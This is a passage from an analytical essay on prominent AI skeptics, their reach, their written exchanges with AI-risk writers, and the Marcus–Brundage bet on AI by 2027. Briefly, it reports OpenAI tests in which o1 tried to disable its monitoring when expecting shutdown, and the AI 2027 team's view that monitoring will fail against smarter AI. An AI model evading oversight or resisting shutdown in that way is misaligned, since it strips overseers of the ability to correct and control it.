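| Where's Your Ed At | Over 49,250 subscribers | End of 2024 |
| Where's Your Ed At | Over 80,000 subscribers | October 2025 |

A *Guardian* profile, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, also puts Zitron's subscriber count at more than 80,000. Only the owner of a mailing list and the company that sends the emails can count its subscribers, so all these figures probably come from the writers.

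### What the figures count

Anyone on the mailing list counts as a subscriber, and most subscribers pay nothing. Substack, which hosts Marcus's newsletter, has 50 million active subscribers and a little over five million paid subscriptions, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. One person can pay for several newsletters, so probably fewer than one subscriber in ten pays. At Understanding AI, fewer than 1% of subscribers pay. Zitron charges $70 a year, so 80,000 subscribers would bring him less than $56,000 a year at Understanding AI's rate, but about $560,000 if one in ten paid.

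Many subscribers don't read what they receive. Zitron reported that 55 to 59% of his subscribers read a typical edition in 2024, which would be 27,000 to 29,000 people. This estimate is rough because email software usually counts a message as read when a hidden image in it loads, and some mail apps load images automatically. His website had 1.8 million unique visitors, about 37 for every subscriber, but that includes people who followed one link and left. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of 60,000 "readers" could be the size of their mailing list or some other count.

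Likes are no better as a measure, because most people who read a post never like it. A dozen posts that Marcus published in October and November 2026 averaged about 240 likes, or one for every 500 subscribers.

Podcast downloads are the easiest figure to inflate, because a download counts even if nobody listens. At the end of 2024 Zitron asked his audience to download every episode of Better Offline and to make their friends and family do the same, because he needed the numbers. By October 2025 the show had reached Spotify's top 20 for technology, but that shows only its rank among other shows.

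### Marcus in the New Yorker

Some of the writers also publish articles in the press. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists his articles for the magazine, including one from April 2026 on why AI would not take readers' jobs yet. More often, a reporter who knows a newsletter asks its author for comment.

The computer scientist Cal Newport consulted Gary Marcus for a New Yorker article about why AI agents had disappointed people in 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Marcus told Newport that LLMs would never be able to deliver what the companies had promised for agents. "They're building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools," he said. *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* is Newport's own account of the article.

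Newport checked part of this. He gave the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a real estate website. He also cited a second expert, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who had complained of "overpredictions" in the industry.

Newport wrote that Karpathy "implicitly agreed" with Marcus, but they disagreed on the main point. Karpathy expected a "Decade of the Agent", meaning that agents would take years to become good, while Marcus had said that agents built on LLMs never would. The menu example supports both predictions equally, since it shows only what one product did in 2025. A magazine's report that Marcus said "never" doesn't show that he is right.

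Newport thought agents were already impressive at programming, and his article was about other office work, so their later progress in programming doesn't refute it. One of his readers agreed with him at first but soon had doubts, because OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on a home computer, made it seem possible that agents would replace some workers within a few years.

### Zitron's figures on public radio

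Luu, who audited Zitron's predictions, calls him the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu has seen. Major outlets that tested Zitron's own calculations are harder to find. The closest case is a January 2025 radio interview, On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, in which he compared the costs of two models. Another newsletter writer, Timothy B. Lee, found the mistakes in Zitron's spreadsheet of Anthropic's revenue.

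The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, and AI stocks had fallen sharply. The host, Brooke Gladstone, told Zitron she had been reading him, and quoted a passage from his newsletter in which he asked whether AI could ever do much more than it already did. Zitron said OpenAI had lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and that he thought Anthropic had lost $2.7 billion. Neither company published its accounts, so the figures must have come from leaks or estimates, but Gladstone didn't ask where he got them.

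Zitron then compared the $5.5 million DeepSeek reported spending to train its V3 model with the $100 million or more he gave for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 18 times as much. Gladstone asked whether anyone could trust DeepSeek's numbers. "We don't have to," he replied, saying that DeepSeek had published its research and anyone could run its models. Gladstone then went on to another subject. Zitron's answer was a good reason to believe the models worked and were cheap to run, but not to believe the training cost. That figure also covered only the final training run, not the research and experiments before it.

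She challenged him again when he said nobody could fix hallucinations, because she thought models had become much better at catching them. He said they hadn't, then conceded that reasoning models had become "slightly better" by checking their work. On the Media may have checked his claims off the air, but on these points listeners heard only his side.

### The profiles of Zitron and his other job

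*The Many Sides of Ed Zitron* (Craggs, 2026), the print version of the *Wired* profile, begins with Zitron's public relations firm, EZPR. The headline material calls him one of the loudest AI haters, "even as he does PR for AI companies". In a passage quoted by Longreads, Craggs writes that Zitron doesn't hide this work but rarely discusses it. In his post at the end of 2024, Zitron told subscribers that he still ran the firm during the day, but he didn't mention any AI clients. *Scientific American* told readers about the firm when it published his essay on OpenAI.

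He has a possible answer to the charge of hypocrisy. In the radio interview he praised self-driving taxis and software that predicts the shapes of proteins, and insisted that they had nothing to do with ChatGPT. A publicist could promote AI of that kind and attack LLMs without contradicting himself, so whether the charge is fair depends on what his clients sell.

His work for AI companies gives him a reason to be kinder to the industry, so it doesn't explain why he attacks it. A client could still benefit if he attacked its competitors, and readers would need to know who his clients are to rule that out. His subscription income gives him a reason to be harsher, because people who pay for criticism of AI companies may leave if he softens it.

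Craggs thinks Zitron appeals to people partly because he promises that the industry will get what it deserves. When On the Media asked how he could be so sure of a collapse, Zitron said, "I feel it in my soul." Craggs also writes that Zitron's analysis is sometimes weak on details such as the cost of running models. The profile includes an especially harsh remark about Zitron from the technology journalist Casey Newton.

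In the *Guardian*, Steve Rose compared Zitron to Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 financial crash, but added that the AI bubble would not necessarily burst. The caveat matters because Burry is famous for having been right, and nobody could know at the time whether Zitron would be.

### Marcus at the Vatican

Marcus, who had testified to the US Senate, met Pope Leo XIV on October 30, 2026, along with other AI researchers and experts. According to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), the Vatican's bioethics academy and the Future of Life Institute sponsored the gathering. The institute published the 2023 pause letter that Marcus signed.

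*Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) describes a small private meeting earlier that day, where Marcus improvised a reply to talks by Stuart Russell, Valérie Pisano and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. He supported many of Tegmark's recommendations to the Vatican's commission on AI. He agreed with Russell that the industry's current path was untenable, and with Pisano that people wrongly treat that path as inevitable. His doubts about LLMs did not stop him from meeting with people who fear far more powerful systems.

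Pope Leo told the group that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. Marcus has made a very similar argument for years. The Pope also opposed legal personhood for machines, asked countries to move toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and called for international institutions that can hold developers accountable. Marcus endorsed all five of the speech's main points and called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders".

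There is no sign that Marcus changed the Pope's mind. The speech repeatedly cites Leo's May encyclical on AI, which came out five months before they met. Leo had also said in September that people should take fears of AI going rogue seriously, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). Marcus himself is the source for what he said that day, and neither the Associated Press report nor Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*, which quoted Tegmark and Russell, mentioned him.

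### Narayanan and Kapoor's standing

Narayanan and Kapoor reach officials mostly as academics. They count policymakers and journalists among their 60,000 readers, but don't say how many of each. *Time* recognized their newsletter in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and Narayanan has won a presidential award for early-career scientists. These honors show that they are well known in the field, but not that any government has followed their advice. They say that even their least disputed proposals had led to no federal action by May 2026.

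### Why confident claims travel further

A reporter usually has room for a sentence or two from each source, which is enough for Marcus's remark about clumsy tools. The research on agents' reliability by Narayanan and Kapoor's group needs more space, because the results varied with the task and the kind of failure, and leaving that out would change their meaning.

Quoting both sides also favors people with strong views. If nine out of ten experts think agents will be useful within five years and the tenth thinks they never will be, an article that quotes one person from each side makes the experts look evenly split.

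Readers may also encourage writers to be confident. Zitron wrote that he was surprised by the support he received whenever he worried he had been too harsh or emotional. His favorite essay was also the harshest he had written. This feedback is misleading, because readers who think a writer has gone too far can just unsubscribe. His mailing list more than doubled that year, but he had also launched a podcast, so his tone may not have been the reason.

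Qualified arguments can also spread, but often without their qualifications. For example, some readers took "normal technology" to mean that AI had stopped improving.

The same seems to be true of people who warn about AI. Catholic Culture's short report on the Vatican meeting quoted Russell as saying that AI developers themselves admitted there was "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeeded in building superhuman machines. Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion in the title of their book, without the condition about current techniques. Hinton is a partial exception. People often quote his p(doom), probably because he helped invent the technology, even though he admits it is a gut feeling.

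AI companies also benefit from this. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. Soon afterwards Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made a similar prediction, which Axios summed up as "2025 is the year of AI agents", with no "may". These are only examples. To find out how much confidence helps, someone would have to collect many statements by the same writers, rate how certain each one is, and count how often the press repeats it.

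No known study measures how these newsletters change their readers' beliefs. The closest are experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which tested a few headlines about the dangers and benefits of AI, not months of skeptical essays. A survey of subscribers wouldn't isolate this effect, because people who already distrust AI companies are more likely to subscribe to Zitron. A researcher could instead recruit people who don't read any of the newsletters, pay a random half of them to read one for six months, and then compare what the two groups believe about AI.

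## Written exchanges between the skeptics and writers on AI risk

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, Marcus spent about a week arguing with Scott Alexander about what it means when one model makes a silly mistake and the next model doesn't. Alexander, a doctor who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously and later helped write AI 2027.

### What a corrected mistake shows

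Marcus had published lists of prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 completed absurdly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. The newer version got five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked it, and he gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. One prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another. GPT-2 had given the total as five, while the newer model correctly gave three.

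Alexander thought the wording of the prompts caused some of the remaining errors. The model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", a sensible completion because Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he changed the prompt to a sentence about the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model completed it with "English".

He expected this cycle to continue, with Marcus finding failures and a bigger model fixing them a year or two later. But he stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, because programmers could have fixed any particular complaint about ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, without making it intelligent.

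In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that a given prompt was more likely to get a correct answer than in GPT-2's time, but he argued that the cause of the failures remained. He wrote that the models still had no internal model of the physical and social world, so he and Ernest Davis could easily find new failures.

Davis also noticed a flaw in the test. Alexander had retried only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't see whether the new one had begun to fail others. The models' answers are also partly random. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each prompt right, and someone retries six that it failed, it will get about three right without having improved. When Davis retried the full set of questions from an article he and Marcus had written about GPT-3, he found a much smaller improvement, with some new mistakes.

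The two men were partly answering different questions. Alexander asked whether known mistakes would disappear, while Marcus asked whether the underlying fault would. Both could be right, since a model can correctly answer every prompt on the published lists and still fail on new ones. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he expected they would. Neither measured how often models failed on new, ordinary problems. That would have been more useful to users, because a fault that ruins one answer in 10,000 matters much less than one that ruins half of them, even if a determined critic can always find an example.

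Alexander then took up Marcus's question in a second Astral Codex Ten essay. He reported that a five-year-old scored 73% on the same questions, while GPT-3 scored 63%. If he used all 15 prompts from his first essay, that is 11 right answers against nine and a half. He argued that a five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so poor answers don't prove that a system lacks the capacity to reason. This is a fair objection to the inference, but it doesn't show that the child and the model failed for the same reason.

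He also pointed out that GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and did better, and that the human brain might have 1,000 times as many as GPT-3, by an estimate he himself called irresponsible. He found it odd to conclude from this that bigger models would never reason well. He thought a system might not need real understanding to be dangerous, because if an AI killed everyone by imitating Alexander the Great and Caesar, it would hardly matter that it was only matching patterns.

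In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had described him as claiming proof when he had claimed only evidence. Marcus then gave his own probabilities, which Alexander compared with his own in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*.

| | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives without another paradigm shift | 40% | 10% |
| AGI arrives without deliberately added symbol manipulation | 66% | 20% |

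Neither Marcus nor Alexander was certain, and Alexander had called his own view of scaling "close to 50-50". They never agreed on what counted as a paradigm shift. Marcus was inclined to include any system that combines an LLM with other components, such as a memory for storing facts. Alexander did not count additions such as sensors or room for longer inputs. Marcus might therefore call a 2026 agent that keeps notes and runs code a new paradigm, while Alexander might not.

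Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole movies and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. Developers have since changed how they train models as well as making them bigger, so a later model could pass this test and he still would not have to post the video.

Alexander changed the word "proves" in his essay and ended the exchange, noting that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days.

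The exchanges between Marcus and Alexander resumed in July 2025, when Alexander announced that he had won a bet with one of his readers about AI-generated images. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, among them a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. On the first try, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. Three more tries also failed. Marcus suspected that the prompts in the bet had leaked into the training data. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. This is a good response to the suspicion of a leak, but Marcus's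 own prompt was harder, so it remained unclear how well GPT-4o could handle more complicated scenes.

In 2026 Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if Marcus's main claim is right and LLMs can't reach AGI, AGI could be close, because someone might soon find a method that can. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least another s. The transformer was nine years old, so the law gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years (1 − 9/(9 + 3)) and a 50% chance within nine.

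This is a weak way to predict when a discovery will happen, and the next big advance might not lead to AGI. But it is a reasonable reply to people who think the limits of LLMs make AGI too remote to worry about. Marcus isn't one of them, as he had told the journalist Casey Newton two years earlier.

### Newton's charge of false comfort

Newton writes the newsletter Platformer and co-hosts the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork. In December 2024, after a conference with many AI safety researchers, he published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer. He divided AI's critics into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and sided with the second group. He feared that people who expected the AI bubble to burst would not prepare for what AI could do.

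His evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and a list of things AI had done that year, such as restoring a patient's lost voice. As evidence of the danger, he cited OpenAI's tests of its model o1, which tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time when it believed that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. He also quoted Amazon's security chief, who had seen attempted attacks rise from about 100 million to 750 million a day. The increase is alarming, but the count alone doesn't show how much of it came from generative AI.

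Newton used Marcus as his main example of a skeptic and repeated Alexander's account of the cycle, adding that GPT-4 had answered all of Marcus's old prompts correctly. Marcus told him by email, much as he had told Alexander, that models often learn the exact published examples but fail on slight variations.

Marcus answered Newton publicly within a day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He first agreed with Newton that society should prepare now for much more dangerous AI, that nobody can guarantee a system will be honest or harmless, and that AI needs serious regulation. He expected LLMs to improve more and more slowly but wrote that he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". If there was even a 5% chance that he was wrong, he argued, governments should act at once, starting with a global treaty, which might take ten years to negotiate.

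That puts Marcus closer to the risk writers than to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't want governments to restrict AI based on probabilities that nobody can justify. Marcus didn't justify his 5% either, but he used it to argue that even a chance that small calls for preparation.

His main objection, which he had made before, was that an AI can be both overrated and dangerous. An army, for instance, might choose targets with a model that hallucinates. He also denied thinking that AGI might never come. He expected it to come eventually, though not soon, and thought LLMs would probably be one part of it.

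Newton had admitted that Marcus didn't quite believe AI was fake, but said Marcus's arguments were useful to people who did. Marcus compared this to holding Taylor Swift responsible for murderers who like her music. Marcus is right that Newton described his views badly. But Newton's worry about readers could still be justified, since someone who reads for years that LLMs don't work may well conclude that they don't need regulating. Newton's description of a skeptic fits Zitron much better than Marcus, but Newton didn't mention Zitron.

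Newton defended his essay in a follow-up for paying subscribers. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus called Newton's concern about superintelligence legitimate but thought any defense against it had to start from a realistic estimate of how much time was left. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how fast LLMs were still improving. Marcus said progress had slowed since 2022 and asked to debate the question on Hard Fork.

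Other skeptics objected to sorting people into two camps. The educator Benjamin Riley proposed at least nine kinds of skeptic, according to Willison (2024). In a passage Marcus quotes, Edward Ongweso Jr. complained that asking whether AI is real or fake reveals nothing about which workplaces are adopting it or why.

### Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 team

Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* came out in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, and people soon treated the two as opposites. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied that summer. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he thought the company was taking unacceptable risks.

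The reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that institutions will adopt AI slowly. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *AI as Normal Technology* that surveys like this include harmless uses. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently counted different things, and neither shows doctors handing decisions over to AI.

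The AI Futures Project's argument centers on adoption by AI companies, governments and armies rather than hospitals. The group thinks that if AI companies use their models to build much better ones, the results will overwhelm the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It expects this recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

The group also denies that the decades it took to develop self-driving cars show a general limit on how fast AI can develop. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently as people do wouldn't need decades. The comparison somewhat understates how much learning driving requires, since a teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. But it shows that the delay came partly from how poorly AI learned, which could change.

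The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and limited access will help control AI while it is roughly as capable as people, and that they can give people more time. But it expects these measures to fail against AI that is much smarter. It compares the problem to that of spy agencies, which have excellent computer security but still have to worry about whether their own employees are working for the enemy.

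Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point. They thought Alexander, whom they took to be the main author, had misunderstood the disagreement. He considered self-improvement the central issue, and they barely discussed it because they think the main limits on AI lie outside the technology. They had also predicted that AI wouldn't clearly beat trained people at forecasting, and he replied that evolution was unlikely to have made humans the best possible forecasters. But they had meant people with good data and software, who improve as their tools do.

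They said a middle ground is hard to find because each side has its own account of how technology changes society, and mixing the two can produce contradictions. The AI 2027 team kept asking them what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045. They refused to answer because they think it depends on choices people haven't made yet, and they describe their view as partly a recommendation. Declining to write a detailed scenario is reasonable, but without even a rough date their opponents had to guess how far ahead the thesis applied. The AI Futures Project guessed 50 to 100 years.

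Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) suggests a coherent position between the skeptics and the writers on AI risk. Its author, Ethan Zuckerman, sympathizes with Narayanan and Kapoor but doubts that "normal" is the right word for software whose makers can't predict what it will do. His example is xAI's Grok, which for about a day brought up a supposed genocide of white South African farmers in answer to unrelated questions.

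### The joint statement

Talking worked better than exchanging essays. Narayanan and Kapoor had eight to ten moderated conversations with people who expect superintelligence. In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team attended a two-day workshop where the participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who also attended, drafted a statement, and the two teams revised it with him. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

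Much of it concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people in virtually everything, but faster and more cheaply. The two teams agreed that:

1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
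4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend.
7. Today's AI must not control critical systems or make important decisions by itself.
8. Developers should disclose more, submit to independent audits and report on safety.
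9. Governments need more expertise of their own.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous.

Both sides made real concessions. The AI 2027 team accepted that a system could do brilliantly on benchmarks and still fail to book a flight. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and their colleague Eli Lifland's was 2035, all two to four years later than in April. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI within ten years would mean their framework had failed. They also agreed that AI would often be misaligned in ways that tests miss, a less reassuring position than the one in their original essay.

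Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that forecast already looks wrong. Less than a year after they made it, OpenAI posted its hundreds of results on open mathematical problems. If mathematics counts as science, the team known for expecting fast progress underestimated AI, as did the team known for expecting slow change.

### How fast research can automate itself

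The statement left one large disagreement. Both teams think automating part of AI research will speed it up only moderately, because the rest will hold it back. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast. At 99% it would go 100 times as fast, and at 100% people would no longer hold it back. The AI 2027 team therefore expects dramatic acceleration once AI can do everything. Narayanan and Kapoor think part of what holds research back isn't research labor, because strong AGI would have to learn from use in the real world.

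Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but code is only one part of research. As the newsletter Second Thoughts notes, the AI 2027 team estimated in 2026 that AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point, although AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of its predicted level. That gap favors Narayanan and Kapoor so far, but it doesn't test what happens when AI can do all of the work, which is when the AI 2027 team expects most of the acceleration.

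Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their essay into a book for 2027. According to Lawfare, the AI 2027 team has published "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence in which the United States and China let each other see their AI research. The plan calls for much more transparency than the joint statement did, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not endorsed it. In November 2025 the two teams were also working on measurements that could show early which of them was right.

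### Skeptics who stay out of these debates

Zitron and the podcasters Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are not known to have had a comparable exchange with a risk writer. Zitron called Newton's rhetoric disgraceful and, in a passage Marcus quotes, accused Newton of repeating what Mark Zuckerberg wants in order to keep his access. Someone who thinks an article is marketing has little reason to answer its arguments. That reasoning doesn't apply to Kokotajlo, who gave up his job at OpenAI, yet Zitron also dismisses AI 2027, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, as fan fiction.

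On their podcast, Bender and Hanna criticize predictions of doom as hype. They reject the idea of superintelligence, so for them, debating whether it will save or kill people would concede too much. The joint statement suggests they may be missing common ground, because the AI 2027 team shares Hanna's concern about people who connect AI to critical systems.

Some people who worry about AI also doubt that arguing with skeptics is worthwhile. After Benjamin Todd criticized Marcus in the 2025 post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether to answer Marcus at all. One thought it could help undecided readers. Another had found that Marcus would admit a mistake when the person pointing it out didn't attack him.

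## Public bets and their terms

When Marcus and Scott Alexander traded essays, each could decide later what would count as a mistake. People who bet have to settle that in advance by agreeing on a date, a criterion, a judge and a stake. Marcus has proposed several such bets since 2022, and most of the problems have been with the criterion.

### The offers to Elon Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five things he thought AI would still not be able to do in 2029:

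1. Watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert. Gluing existing libraries together would not count.
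5. Turn arbitrary written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. Marcus offered $100,000, and several people matched it, starting with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa. Within days, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) repeated the offer with the stake raised to $500,000. Musk did not reply.

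Marcus left the terms unfinished, naming no judge and putting off the ground rules. *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, points out that "in 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three tasks. That fits the word "general" but makes the bet harder for Musk to win. If Musk had accepted the original version, he could have objected to the change.

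Musk might well have won the bet. According to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters on another prediction site gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the five tasks before 2030. Musk's silence is therefore poor evidence that he doubted his own forecast, especially since $500,000 is very little money to him.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet $1 million against it, and that an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise that to $10 million. Musk would probably have lost. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of many people's forecasts, rates a similar prediction by Musk as mostly false, though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. In August 2026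 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he offered to bet another million and again got no answer.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage did accept a bet. He is an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published these terms:

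- Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.
- If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.
- A panel of judges decides. Both men must agree on its members, and the judges may consult anyone and take months.
- Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is fine.
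- A task counts if AI could do it for roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried.

Marcus and Brundage took most of the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists but dropped cooking and other physical work, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Each promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, so the winner only chooses the charity for both donations.

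Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning, p, satisfies 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), which gives p = 20/22, or about 91%. The announcement describes his view only as "strong confidence", and he is not known to have published a probability. His confidence may have been lower than 91%, since he also wanted a public test of his views and had little to lose. He would give away $20,000 whether he won or lost, so if he liked Marcus's charity nearly as much as his own, losing would matter little to him. The break-even point would still be 91%, because the pledge shrinks his possible gain and loss in the same proportion.

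The odds are even weaker evidence of what Marcus believed, because the bet was a good one for him as long as he put Brundage's chance of winning below 91%. He and Brundage later added a note in which they asked readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. If they were right, a fair stake for him would have been only about $410 against Marcus's $2,000.

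The threshold of eight is harder to meet than it looks because three of the ten tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Brundage needs AI to complete at least one of those three even if it does everything else. If he were certain of the other seven, and the three prize-level tasks were independent of each other, he would need about a 55% chance on each to reach 91% overall (1 − 0.45³ ≈ 0.91).

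### The ten tasks in December 2026

No panel has ruled on any of the tasks. "Arguable" in the table means that a reasonable judge could decide either way.

| Task | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new movie, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Arguable | Models can process video, but the terms don't set an acceptable error rate |
| 2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about them | Arguable, probably met | A whole novel fits into a current model's input; Metaculus forecasters gave the similar 2022 task 99% by 2030 |
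| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | Arguable | Models can look up sources, but judges must assess quality |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Arguable, close to met | A nearly perfect score on unfamiliar puzzle games, in one setup |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Arguable | Software can check that a case exists, but not that a brief persuades |
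| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert or from a description | Arguable | AI writes far larger programs, but few are free of bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction books almost alone | Unmet | No known example |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost alone | Unmet | No known example |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries almost alone | Arguable | AI has solved famous problems, but in mathematics |
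| 10. Turn written proofs into checkable form | Arguable, close to met | AI has done this for very long proofs, but not in the agreed test |

On this reading, eight tasks are arguable and none is clearly met, so Brundage would win today only if all eight were judged in his favor, though he has another year.

The best evidence on games is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring, so the higher score probably counts. But ARC-AGI-3 tests only puzzle games, and the bet's phrase "almost any new video game" would also cover fast action games.

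For programming, the requirement that the code be "bug-free" matters more than the 10,000-line length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some easily checked software jobs that would take a person years or even decades. But a non-expert who asks for a new program may not notice when it is wrong. Even professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug, so a judge who took "bug-free" literally would be asking for more than human skill.

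Marcus and Brundage made the proof task more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. An AI must now convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The papers may rely only on results already in libraries of checkable mathematics, or on results that take at most N extra pages to reach. The announcement lists N as "TBA". An AI that converts 95% of such papers correctly would pass only 36% of the time (0.95^20). An even chance of passing would require 96.6%.

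In February 2026 the Topos Institute (2026) still thought that conversion required extensive human work. One problem it listed was ensuring that the formal version means the same as the original, because a computer can verify every step in a proof of the wrong theorem. AI has since improved enormously, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in checkable form. However, the bet requires an AI to follow someone else's proof, which may be harder to formalize than a proof of its own, where it can choose an easy route. The task looks achievable, but nobody is known to have run the 20-paper test.

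### What "caliber" means

The ninth task may decide the bet, since it is the prize-level task that AI has come closest to doing. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether a proof can be a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery and whether this one shifted a paradigm. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it confirmed what they thought. A counterexample that Alpöge found with Claude in July surprised people more, because it disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain functions can be reversed. But Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to him, complained to Fortune that such results give mathematicians the "how" without the "why".

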